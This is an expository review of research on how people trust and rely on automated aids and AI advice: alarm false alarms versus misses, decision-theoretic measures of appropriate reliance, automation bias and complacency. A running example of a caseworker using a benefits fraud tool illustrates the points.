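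According to *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012), a rational person would decide whether to act on an alarm based only on how often alarms are right, and whether to stay passive based only on how often silence is right. False alarms mostly affect how often alarms are right. If the fraud tool flagged 5 per cent of honest claims instead of 10, a flag would be right about 28 per cent of the time instead of 16, while the chance of fraud in an unflagged claim would stay at about 0.1 per cent. Misses mostly affect how often silence is right. If the tool missed 25 per cent of frauds instead of 5, the chance of fraud in an unflagged claim would be five times as high, while the share of flags that were right would only fall from 16 to 13 per cent.

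With the original numbers, the caseworker can safely leave unflagged files unopened. Opening them would be worth it only if missing a fraud were more than 882 times as bad as reading a file for nothing. Many false alarms may annoy her and make her doubt the tool in general, but they give her no reason to check the claims it did not flag.

In experiments, however, people seem to let false alarms affect both responses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for failures. Some students had no help, and others had an automated aid that announced failures. Over 80 trials, half of which contained a failure, the aid made no errors for one group, 32 false alarms for another and 32 misses for a third. Students knew whether their aid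 made errors and, if so, which kind.

Misses had the effect Meyer's analysis predicts. Students whose aid missed failures watched the gauge more and tracked the target less well than those with a perfect aid. But when their aid sounded, they responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as students with a perfect aid (0.41 seconds). They had no reason to hesitate, since their aid never gave a false alarm.

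False alarms hurt performance more. Students with the aid that gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real failure after an alarm. It made sense for them to check first, since only 40 of their 72 alarms were real. Surprisingly, they also tracked the target worse while the aid was silent, even though it never missed a failure and they could have ignored the gauge during those periods. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid at all.

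Dixon and colleagues suggest several explanations. Frequent alarms may be distracting. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may lower people's trust in the whole system. Or students may have looked at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alarm, though one would expect that to speed up their responses, and they responded more slowly. With about eight students in each group, the experiment was too small to show which explanation is right.

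Wiczorek and colleagues tested whether false alarms matter more than misses because they are easier to notice. They showed 60 students blurred grids of digits and asked whether each grid contained a 3. Before each grid, a red or green cue indicated whether the digit was there. After each answer, the students learned whether they had been right, so false alarms and misses were about equally easy to notice. Making the green cue less accurate did not change how students responded to the red one. But when the red cue was right 75 per cent of the time instead of 95, students stopped relying on the green cue, though it was right 90 per cent of the time in both conditions.

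Wiczorek and colleagues conclude that visibility alone cannot explain the effect. They suggest that people may be more afraid of missing something than of raising a false alarm, and so stop being passive as soon as they have any doubts about the system. In all four conditions, students would have done better by following the cues and ignoring the pictures.

Designers are sometimes right to accept false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, point out that designers usually make alarms very sensitive because they consider misses worse, and that this produces many false alarms when the events are rare. In some air traffic control systems, well over half of the alarms may be false. In their experiments, student pilots performed a tracking task similar to flying while watching a display for possible collisions. Pilots whose system gave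 four false alarms for every miss were less inclined to act on alerts than pilots whose system made the two errors equally often, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better.

Overall accuracy may partly explain the difference from Dixon's result. The pilots' system was right about 75 per cent of the time in both versions, whereas the students' imperfect aids were right only 60 per cent of the time. Wickens and Colcombe report that below about 75 per cent, people may go on depending on a system when they would do better to ignore it. Waiting may also have helped the pilots, since it becomes clearer over time whether two aircraft will come too close. Waiting helps a caseworker only if new records arrive in the meantime.

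### Relying too much, or relying in the wrong cases

Researchers commonly say that people rely on AI advice appropriately if they accept it when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. This definition depends on hindsight. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, use the example of someone who sees a forecast and takes an umbrella on a day when it doesn't rain. Taking the umbrella was still the right decision if it had the better expected result given the forecast. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) likewise holds that any definition of appropriate reliance must account for how little the person knew at the time. On this view, a caseworker who reads a flagged file and finds nothing wrong has not over-relied on the tool.

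Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show that the usual definition can also lead to contradictory conclusions. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. But researchers who apply the usual definition to such results often find that most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests they rely on it too much.

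Guo and colleagues start with the cases in which the person and the AI disagree, because when they agree, it is unclear whether the person relied on the AI. They define the person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They then compare the person's results with those of an imaginary rational decision-maker who chooses between the person's answer and the AI's.

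The rational baseline, R₀, is what this decision-maker would score by always following whichever of the two is better overall. The rational benchmark, R, is the score from choosing the better one in each case, given everything known about that case. The appropriate reliance level is how often the rational decision-maker would go with the AI. A third score, Rᵐ, is the best that anyone could achieve while following the AI exactly as often as the real person does. If B is the real person's score, there are two kinds of loss:

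Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Dividing each loss by R − R₀ expresses it as a share of the maximum possible gain from combining the person's and the AI's judgements.

Suppose the caseworker and the fraud tool disagree about 100 claims. In 40 of them the claimant has one employer, and the tool is right 36 times. In the other 60 the claimant has several employers, and the tool is right only 18 times. Following the tool every time would give 54 correct decisions, and following her own judgement every time would give 46. The baseline is the higher of these, 54. She could reach the benchmark of 78 by following the tool on the 40 claims with one employer and her own judgement on the other 60, so the appropriate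 reliance level is 40 per cent.

Suppose she follows the tool for 50 of the 100 claims, 20 with one employer and 30 with several. She can expect 50 correct decisions, fewer than if she had followed the tool on every claim. Had she followed it on the best 50 claims instead, she could expect 74. She loses 4 correct decisions by relying on the tool slightly too often and 24 by relying on it in the wrong cases. Dividing by the possible gain of 24 gives a reliance loss of about 0.17 and a discrimination loss of 1. Lowering her trust in the tool would help her very little, but telling her that it does badly on claims with several employers could help a great deal.

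Guo and colleagues found much the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues. Participants had answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with the help of an AI system about as accurate as they were. Some saw only its recommendation, and others also saw explanations of one or two of its most likely answers. People with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations didn't clearly improve their performance further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the system too much.

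The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on the AI more than the rational decision-maker would have, but this caused very little loss. Nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss, which explanations did not significantly reduce. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people recognise the questions on which the AI is likely to fail, rather than raise or lower their overall trust in it.

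The size of that discrimination loss should be interpreted cautiously. Almost every question in such an experiment is unique, so there is no good way to estimate how often the AI is right on similar questions. The main calculation treats the collected data as the whole truth, which gives the rational decision-maker something close to an answer key, so no real person could match its performance. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together to make the benchmark less demanding, and they report that their conclusions held.

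How much people rely on an AI overall matters more when it is much more accurate than they are. In another of the reanalysed experiments, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51 per cent of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87 per cent of the time. Always following the AI was close to the best anyone could do, so participants would have done better by accepting more of its advice.

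Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, looked for both problems in ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time. Overall, people were correct in roughly 52 per cent of disagreements, whereas always following the AI would have made them correct in about 62 per cent. So they relied on it too little overall, and they were also not very good at telling its good advice from its bad.

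Because people have such trouble judging advice, Berger and colleagues propose having the person decide without seeing the AI's answer. If the person and the AI disagree, a second person who also has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice, but it needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. The benefits office would have to pay a second caseworker to read many of its files.

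### When the probabilities and costs are unknown

All these calculations assume that someone knows the probabilities and how bad each error would be, but studies often don't give participants that information. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of decisions with AI advice, 39 of which concluded that people had decided badly in some way. Only 10 of the 39 had given participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one condition. If a study doesn't tell participants how it will score their answers, for instance, they may be making good decisions about a different problem from the one the researchers had in mind.

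A benefits office faces more uncertainty than an experimenter. Its figure for the tool's accuracy might come from a supplier's test in a region where 2 per cent of claims are fraudulent. If only 0.5 per cent of local claims are fraudulent, the tool with the same error rates would be right in about 4.6 per cent of its flags. That is just below the 4.8 per cent threshold, so the flagged files would no longer be worth reading.

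The office can find out how often flags are right by investigating flagged claims properly, but that tells it nothing about the frauds the tool missed. To estimate those, it would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims as well. Separating reliance loss from discrimination loss takes still more, since the office would also need to know what the caseworker would have decided without the tool. Guo and colleagues assume that people form their own view of a case before they consult the AI. A caseworker who sees the flag as soon as she opens the claim may never form one. (Measures computed from how often people switch to the AI's answer have the same difficulty.)

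The threshold rule is still useful with rough numbers. If the caseworker knows only that between 10 and 25 per cent of flags are right, she should read every flagged file, because the whole range is above the 4.8 per cent threshold for reading one. The threshold for stopping payments, 20 per cent, falls within that range, so the rule gives no clear answer there and more evidence would be worth having. Two tools can sometimes be compared without knowing how bad each kind of mistake is, because a tool with fewer false alarms and no more misses than another is better either way.

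The rule can also be applied in reverse, to infer from the office's policy how it must be weighing the two kinds of error. With 980 false flags for every 190 correct ones, stopping payments on a flag alone makes sense only if missing a fraud is more than 5.2 times as bad as cutting off an honest claimant. Managers who adopt that policy are committed to this judgement, even if they have never discussed it. They may reach it by counting only the office's money and staff time, because wrongly stopping a payment takes little of either. If they also count the claimant's unpaid rent, the same flags may justify only a review of the file.

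## Whether trust predicts how people rely on automation

Designers of automated systems often try to match users' trust to what the system can do, expecting users to rely on it appropriately as a result. This works only if people trust the system more when it is more likely to be right, and if they act on that trust.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms for how well trust matches a system. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. Resolution is how much trust differs between levels of capability, so someone who trusts a good system barely more than a bad one has poor resolution. Specificity is how far trust applies to a particular part of the system or a particular period, instead of to the whole system all the time.

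A person's trust in a tool can match its average accuracy and still be too high or too low in every case. When the fraud tool disagreed with the caseworker about 100 claims, it was right on 90 per cent of the 40 with one employer and 30 per cent of the 60 with several, or 54 per cent overall. If she expects it to be right 54 per cent of the time on any claim, her trust is calibrated on average, but it is 36 points too low for claims with one employer and 24 points too high for the rest. She would then follow the tool every time and get 54 claims right, when she could have got 78 right by following it only on claims with one employer.

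Her trust has no resolution, because she trusts the tool equally where it is excellent and where it is worse than chance. More specific trust would help her, since she could then trust the tool to read a single employer's records but not to combine several employers' records. The operators of the simulated pasteurisation plant had this kind of specific trust, since a fault in one controller did not make them distrust others that worked independently. Trust can also be specific in time, for example if she trusts the tool less in the weeks after a software update.

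Many studies ask people only how much they trust the system as a whole. That question does not measure whether trust varies from one claim to the next, so even an accurate rating may not predict well which recommendations someone will follow.

### How closely trust and reliance go together

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed experiments that measured both people's trust in automation and their reliance on it, which the paper calls "dependence". On average, the correlation between the two across people was quite low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily rely on it more.

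An earlier version of the review, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), reports an average correlation of 0.15 between trust and reliance, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation suggests that differences in trust account for about 2 per cent of the differences in reliance. If both follow bell curves, about 55 in 100 people with above-average trust would rely on the automation more than average, compared with about 45 in 100 people with below-average trust.

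The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from an experiment by Muir and Moray with only six people, and another correlation from their work, also based on six people, was −0.16. One of the other studies gave a value for its significant correlation but not for a non-significant one, so the true average may be a little lower.

Poor measurement usually makes correlations look weaker than they are, and researchers do not agree on how to measure trust. Patton cites a review that found more than 30 measures. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) found that trust questionnaires can measure two distinct things. The true correlation could therefore be somewhat stronger than 0.15, but it would have to be far stronger for anyone to predict a person's reliance from their trust.

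A correlation across people is also weak evidence of what happens when one person's trust changes. One operator may rate nearly everything eight out of ten and another five, yet both may switch the automation off when their rating drops by two points. Across the 18 operators in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, the correlations between trust and use were slightly negative, from −0.17 to −0.23. But when Lee and Moray later followed operators from trial to trial, changes in trust relative to self-confidence helped predict when the operators used automatic control.

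The low correlation is strong evidence against the idea that trust largely determines reliance, but weaker evidence on whether people need some minimum of trust. Perhaps nearly everyone in these experiments trusted the automation enough to use it, and differences above that level mattered little. People who trust a system too little to use it may be rare in a laboratory, where an experimenter has just given it to them.

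### What happens when reliability changes

Patton and Wickens looked separately at experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability increased both trust and dependence, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. A supplier that improved its fraud tool and used a survey of caseworkers' trust to judge the effect would probably overestimate how much their behaviour had changed.

These experiments show that reliability affects both trust and reliance, but not whether it affects reliance by changing trust. The caseworker may follow a more reliable tool because she trusts it more, or the tool's record may change her trust and her habits separately. Patton cites several studies in which trust helped explain the effect of reliability on dependence. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that trust has this role only when the operator faces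 a clear choice and depending on the system carries some risk. If they are right, trust should affect a pilot's reliance more than the caseworker's, because the claimant bears most of the risk of the caseworker's decisions.

Two systems can also lower trust equally but change behaviour in opposite ways. *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 68 people monitored simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions. The aid was prone either to misses or to false alarms, which the researchers made equally noticeable. Trust fell by a similar amount in both cases, but people acted on alarms more often when the aid was prone to misses, and took no action during silence more often when it was prone to false alarms. Both responses make sense, as Meyer's analysis of alarms implies, and a general trust rating could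 not have predicted either.

Trust and reliance can also diverge when a task is difficult. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, automation tends to make more errors as its task gets harder, and visible errors lower people's trust. But people also find the task harder, so they may depend on the automation more, sometimes even when they would do better alone.

Pilots under pressure seem to behave similarly. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) studied 17 military aviators who managed four simulated flight tasks at once and could hand over each one to automation. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to hand over some tasks than others, and more likely to accept a prompt to use the automation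 when their workload was high. The study was large enough to show these effects of task type and workload, but far too small to detect a weak effect of trust, since reliably finding a correlation of 0.15 takes about 350 people.

### Measuring reliance by when people switch

Researchers can measure appropriate reliance directly, without measuring trust. They usually ask for the person's own answer, show the AI's answer, and then ask for a final decision. From these answers, they calculate two scores. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when their own was wrong and the AI's was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the person keeps their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

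Suppose the caseworker judges 100 claims as fraudulent or honest, sees the AI's judgement of each, and then decides:

| Who is right at first | Claims | What the caseworker does | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | Keeps her answer | 50 |
| Only the AI | 30 | Switches in 24 | 24 |
| Only the caseworker | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 78 |

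Her relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 0.80, and her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. She would have got 60 claims right alone, so the AI helped her a good deal. But the AI alone would have got 80 right, and she could have reached 90 by switching to its answer only when it was right.

She switched to the AI's answer in 80 per cent of disagreements when the AI was right and in 60 per cent when it was wrong, so she was only slightly better than chance at telling when it was right. If she had switched in the same number of disagreements at random, she would have made 75 correct decisions on average.

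It is easy to raise one score by lowering the other. Someone who always switches gets 1 for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance. The scores also don't reflect how often each kind of disagreement occurs. Suppose a warning makes the caseworker more sceptical, so that she switches in only 18 of the 30 claims but keeps her own answer in 8 of the 10. Her scores are now 0.60 and 0.80, and their average has risen from 0.60 to 0.70, but she gets only 76 claims right instead of 78.

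Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because agreement alone doesn't show that the person relied on the AI. In *Why not both?* (2023), an experiment on showing people a model's explanations and confidence, participants rated how much they had relied on the model for each prediction. In 29 per cent of the trials where they agreed with it, they rated their reliance below 3 out of 7. In trials where they switched to the model's answer, their reliance ratings rose by 33 per cent, but their trust ratings rose by only 5.5 per cent.

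However, the two scores depend on hindsight. If the caseworker cannot tell from the files which disagreements the AI gets wrong, she cannot reliably make 90 correct decisions. By the decision-theoretic standard, her best policy is then to accept every recommendation and get 80 right.

### What 22 studies of appropriate reliance found

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (April 2026), Muhammad Raees and Konstantinos Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. They found three competing views of what to count. Ten studies took the traditional view, which compares the person's final decision with the AI's advice in every case. Ten took the appropriateness view, which is the source of the two switching scores. Two took the dominance view, which measures whether the AI's influence made decisions better or worse.

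The choice of view can change the results considerably. The AI was wrong on 20 of the caseworker's 100 claims, and she ended up with the same wrong answer on 16 of them, so on the traditional view she over-relied 80 per cent of the time. But she had made ten of those mistakes before she saw the AI's advice. On the appropriateness view, these ten claims are excluded, and her over-reliance is 60 per cent because she abandoned a correct answer on six of the other ten. Her under-reliance is 7.5 per cent on the traditional view (6 of the 80 claims the AI got right) and 20 per cent on the appropriateness view (6 of the 30 among those 80 that she first got wrong). On the dominance view, the main result would be that the AI's influence corrected 24 of her decisions and spoiled six.

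Raees and Papangelis also found that attempts to improve reliance helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. The count treats large and small effects alike. It also mixes things designers can add with circumstances they may have to accept, such as difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the system, which are both listed as harmful.

The results may not carry over to people at work, because 20 of the 22 studies used novices. In about half, the researchers acknowledged using laypeople on tasks unrelated to their expertise, and seven studies used a simulated AI system. A caseworker with ten years' experience may be better than a novice at spotting the AI's mistakes, or less willing to correct her own. Most of the studies also measured reliance in single decisions, so they provide little evidence of how reliance changes as someone gets used to a system.

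### Explanations, uncertainty and answering first

Explaining an AI's answers has had disappointing results as a way to help people judge them. Raees and Papangelis list two common kinds of explanation as having no effect on appropriate reliance: those that show similar examples and those that show which features of a case mattered. Explanations that reason from a rule to an answer did better. In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues likewise found that explanations did not significantly reduce the losses from following an AI in the wrong cases.

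Another approach is to show how uncertain the AI's answers are. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of doing this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They asked 192 people eight hard medical questions and gave them a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could check an answer by opening its links or searching the web. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the less certain words.

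Shading increased how often people agreed with the AI, from 67.4 to 73.0 per cent of cases. Agreement rose about as much when the AI was wrong (from 51.7 to 57.3 per cent) as when it was right (from 82.7 to 88.6), so the shading did not help people tell good answers from bad ones. It also did not significantly change their confidence in the AI's answers, so reliance again rose without a clear rise in trust.

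The diagram discouraged checking but did not increase agreement. People who saw it opened a link for 31.8 per cent of the questions, compared with 55.7 per cent in the group that saw no information about uncertainty, and they also searched the web less. The diagram partly explained each answer by showing the claims for and against it. One participant who saw it did not verify anything because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". So a clear explanation may make people feel that somebody has already done the checking.

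None of the three displays improved accuracy. The group without uncertainty information got 65.7 per cent of questions right, and the others got between 61.7 and 64.8 per cent, but these differences were not significant. The AI's answers came from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and language models' confidence scores are often too high, so better estimates of uncertainty might help more. The displays also differed in both format and detail, so Villavicencio and colleagues cannot say whether the number of scores or how they were presented made the difference.

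*Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* tested the effect of highlighting text in two randomised experiments. People trusted accurate health information from an AI more than inaccurate information, but the difference was smaller among those who had learned to depend on AI, so their trust had poorer resolution in Lee and See's terms. Highlighting had no significant effect on trust and did not reduce over-reliance among highly dependent users.

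The third approach is to ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI's. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", a term for designs that make people think before they can accept advice. Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods that helped. However, 20 of their 22 studies already asked for an initial answer, because researchers need one to see whether people switch. Much of the evidence on explanations and uncertainty therefore comes from people who had answered first, and many of them still relied on the AI when they shouldn't have.

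Answering first also seems to offer limited protection if people see the AI's advice afterwards. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, a consistently wrong assistant often persuaded people even though they had all answered on their own first. Berger and colleagues got better results by hiding the AI's answer altogether. Neither study compared answering first with seeing the advice immediately, so neither shows how much answering first helps on its own.

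Keeping the person's judgement independent looks the most promising of the three approaches, but it takes extra time on every case. It could also make people cling to their first answers. If that happened to the caseworker, she would keep her first answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. She might then make fewer correct decisions, like the sceptical caseworker with higher average scores.

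### Whether studies measure trust separately from reliance

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, even though they are different concepts. Studies of either may count how often people follow an AI's advice. A study that uses this count for both cannot show that calibrated trust leads to appropriate reliance, because it has measured only one behaviour.

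Researchers fairly commonly treat reliance as a measure of trust. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, notes that some researchers call reliance "trust behavior". *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* describes reliance as a behavioural proxy for trust, but acknowledges that the strength of the link varies widely. If the correlation across people is anywhere near 0.15, reliance is a very poor proxy.

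*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) recommends measuring trust and reliance separately, using questionnaires for trust and observed behaviour for reliance, such as how far people move their own estimate towards the AI's. Questionnaires can measure trust reasonably well. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes research on a widely used trust scale and a three-item version of it. Scores on both changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. People's intentions may not match what they do, however, especially for a caseworker whose manager or deadline may determine whether they rely on the system.

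Patton suggests that how often people look at the automation may be a better behavioural measure of trust than reliance. People who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. That average comes from two studies with 41 people in total. It excludes a third study, in which people had to click to get more information and the correlation was positive. Looking is also a behaviour, so using it to measure trust would have the same problem as using reliance.

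Trust may be worth measuring even where it predicts little about reliance, because two caseworkers who follow the same recommendations could experience the work very differently. Patton points out that someone who has to depend on a system they distrust may find the work more stressful and have too little attention left for other tasks because they are monitoring the system.

Another reply is that decision theory supplies the better definition of appropriate reliance that researchers need. Benk and Sokol answer that the framework of Guo and colleagues works only when the possible outcomes, their values and the available choices are already settled. They give the example of a hiker who asks an AI system which path is shorter as a storm approaches. The hiker follows the system's correct advice, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. By the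 usual measures, the hiker relied on the system appropriately. But the hiker asked the wrong question, because waiting or turning back might have been better than taking either path.

Their point about measurement applies to studies that infer trust from behaviour, but not to those in Patton and Wickens's review, which measured trust and behaviour separately. Their broader point is harder to answer, because it applies even when researchers measure everything well. An investigation can usually establish whether a claim is fraudulent, so the office can check whether its staff follow the fraud tool in the right cases. It is much harder to score a caseworker who asks an AI assistant what to do about a claimant who has broken a reporting rule, looks after a sick parent and will lose his flat if the payments stop. She could accept sound advice about the rule without considering whether to phone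 him first.

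## Why human checking weakens when a system usually works

In many experiments on reliance, the aid is wrong a third or half of the time, so participants have plenty of errors to find. Systems used in workplaces may fail much less often. Suppose a benefits office installs a system that calculates each claimant's payment, and a caseworker has to sign off on the result. If the system gets one claim in a hundred wrong, she may check every calculation at first, then start signing without reading after a few months of finding almost no errors.

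Researchers call it complacency when a person checks an automated system less than she should. A related term, automation bias, means giving an automated recommendation more weight than the evidence warrants, or failing to notice a problem because the system did not report it. Both terms imply a mistake, but checking a good system less can also be sensible.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used examples from industrial plants and cockpits to explain why checking is hard to sustain. Designers who think human operators are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Usually people are left to watch the system and take over when it fails, and both jobs get harder as the system gets better.

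Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write readings in a log to keep them alert, but this doesn't work very well either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

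Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice keeps overshooting the target and correcting. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like a novice. Yet people usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried that later operators would lack the manual experience that early automated plants depended on.

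The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. People who controlled plants manually sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in suddenly has had no such preparation and must act on very little information.

This last problem is less severe in a benefits office, because a claim does not change while the caseworker reads it. It would be worse if an AI agent had exchanged messages with the claimant for three months and then passed the case to the caseworker with a deadline that afternoon. The loss of skill affects caseworkers more directly. A caseworker who spent ten years calculating payments by hand may notice that a figure looks wrong, but a colleague who has only approved the system's figures has had little chance to develop that ability.

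Bainbridge's more basic objection is that it is odd to ask a person to check the system's calculations if the office bought it because it calculates better than people do. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task and thinks a person can at most judge whether the result seems acceptable. That is probably too pessimistic for benefit claims, because the caseworker may be unable to reproduce a complicated calculation but can still notice that the system has counted the same job twice.

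*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper based mostly on other people's studies and on knowledge of industrial plants. It gives good reasons to expect checking to weaken, but doesn't measure how much.

### Missing a problem and following a wrong recommendation

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared people doing the same flight tasks with and without an automated aid. Aviation Today (2000) described it as the first study to make that comparison directly. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

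Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also pressing the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 events in all. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could make mistakes but said that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

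On six events the aid failed to prompt the student. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of these events, while students without it missed 3 per cent. On another six events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 65 per cent of the time. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Researchers call the first kind of mistake an omission error and the second a commission error. When the aid gave no alert, only a habit of scanning the gauges would have helped, because nothing prompted the student to look at them. A wrong instruction gave the student something to check. Similarly, a caseworker in the benefits office may never open a claim that the system has wrongly left alone, but if she opens one because the system has proposed stopping it, she has the contrary evidence in front of her.

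The comparison with unaided students is strong evidence that the aid caused most of the missed events. The wrong instructions have no such comparison, because students without an aid had no instructions to follow. The 65 per cent figure also doesn't show whether students failed to look at the gauges or looked and believed the aid anyway.

Students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer right on the 12 where it failed. Whether the aid was worth having therefore depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If mistakes on those 12 events had been twice as harmful as the others, the students would have been better off without the aid.

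The students underestimated the aid's reliability. It correctly announced 94 per cent of events, but their average estimate was 81 per cent. Correcting that estimate would have meant raising their opinion of the aid, which seems unlikely to have made them check it more. But students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44) and follow more wrong instructions (0.66). They answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight.

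It is less clear where the students' attention went. Those with the aid were no better at keeping the symbol on the target, and they did not report finding the session easier or making less effort. The experiment lasted little more than an hour and the aid failed on 12 events in 100, so it cannot show that checking fades over months of good performance by a system. If anything, it suggests that people check less as soon as they have an aid, even one that fails fairly often.

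Skitka also describes a larger study in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some had training that warned them about these two kinds of error, and some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Across all conditions, participants still missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce.

### Experts make these errors too

Professional pilots have made mistakes similar to those of students, who may not care much about a simulated gauge when taking part for course credit. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew-alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine, even though researchers had reminded them beforehand that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire.

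The pilots themselves did not think their response was reasonable caution, though it is sometimes right to act on an alarm that is probably false. In a questionnaire afterwards, they correctly said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running, but they had not followed this rule at the time.

Workload may be part of the reason. The military aviators studied by Ranes and colleagues accepted automation more readily when they were busy, which is presumably also when they had the least attention to spare for checking it. Aviation Today reports other explanations from the 1999 study: people take mental shortcuts, put in less effort when they share a task, and tend to defer to a computer as they would to an authority. These explanations suggest different remedies, since giving a pilot more time would help with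 workload but might do little about deference.

### Trust and where people look

If trust weakens checking, people who trust a system more should look at it less. Patton's review found some sign of this in two small studies. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments that measured both trust and eye movements. Operators who had more trust in the automation's performance looked less often at the task it was handling. The analysis found no such relationship for trust based on how the automation worked or why its designers had built it.

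That pattern is plausible, because a system's good record, unlike its worthy purpose, is a direct reason to expect no failure in the next minute. But there were only three experiments, and the correlation does not show that trust made people look away. Operators busy with other tasks may have seen fewer of the automation's mistakes and therefore trusted it more.

In a later experiment, Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to autonomy*, found that trust rose with repeated exposure to a system while attention to its signals declined. They suggest that the exposure can help people match their trust to what the system can do. The same two trends could also be interpreted as growing complacency. We can't tell which interpretation is right without knowing how much checking the system needed.

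### When checking less makes sense

Checking is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than its cost. Let q be the chance that the system's output is wrong, d the chance that a check would catch the error, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, and k the cost of a check. Then the caseworker should check when

q × d × L > k

Suppose a check takes ten minutes of her time, which costs £5, and catches 80 per cent of errors, and that an uncaught error costs the claimant and the office £600 altogether. Checking is worth it if more than about 1 per cent of the calculations are wrong. If 5 per cent are wrong, each check saves £24 on average and she should check them all. If an update lowers the error rate to 0.5 per cent, each check saves only £2.40 and her time is better spent on something else.

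Even a conscientious caseworker should check less as the system improves, unless the law requires a person to review each decision. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which performance was worse with computer assistance, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

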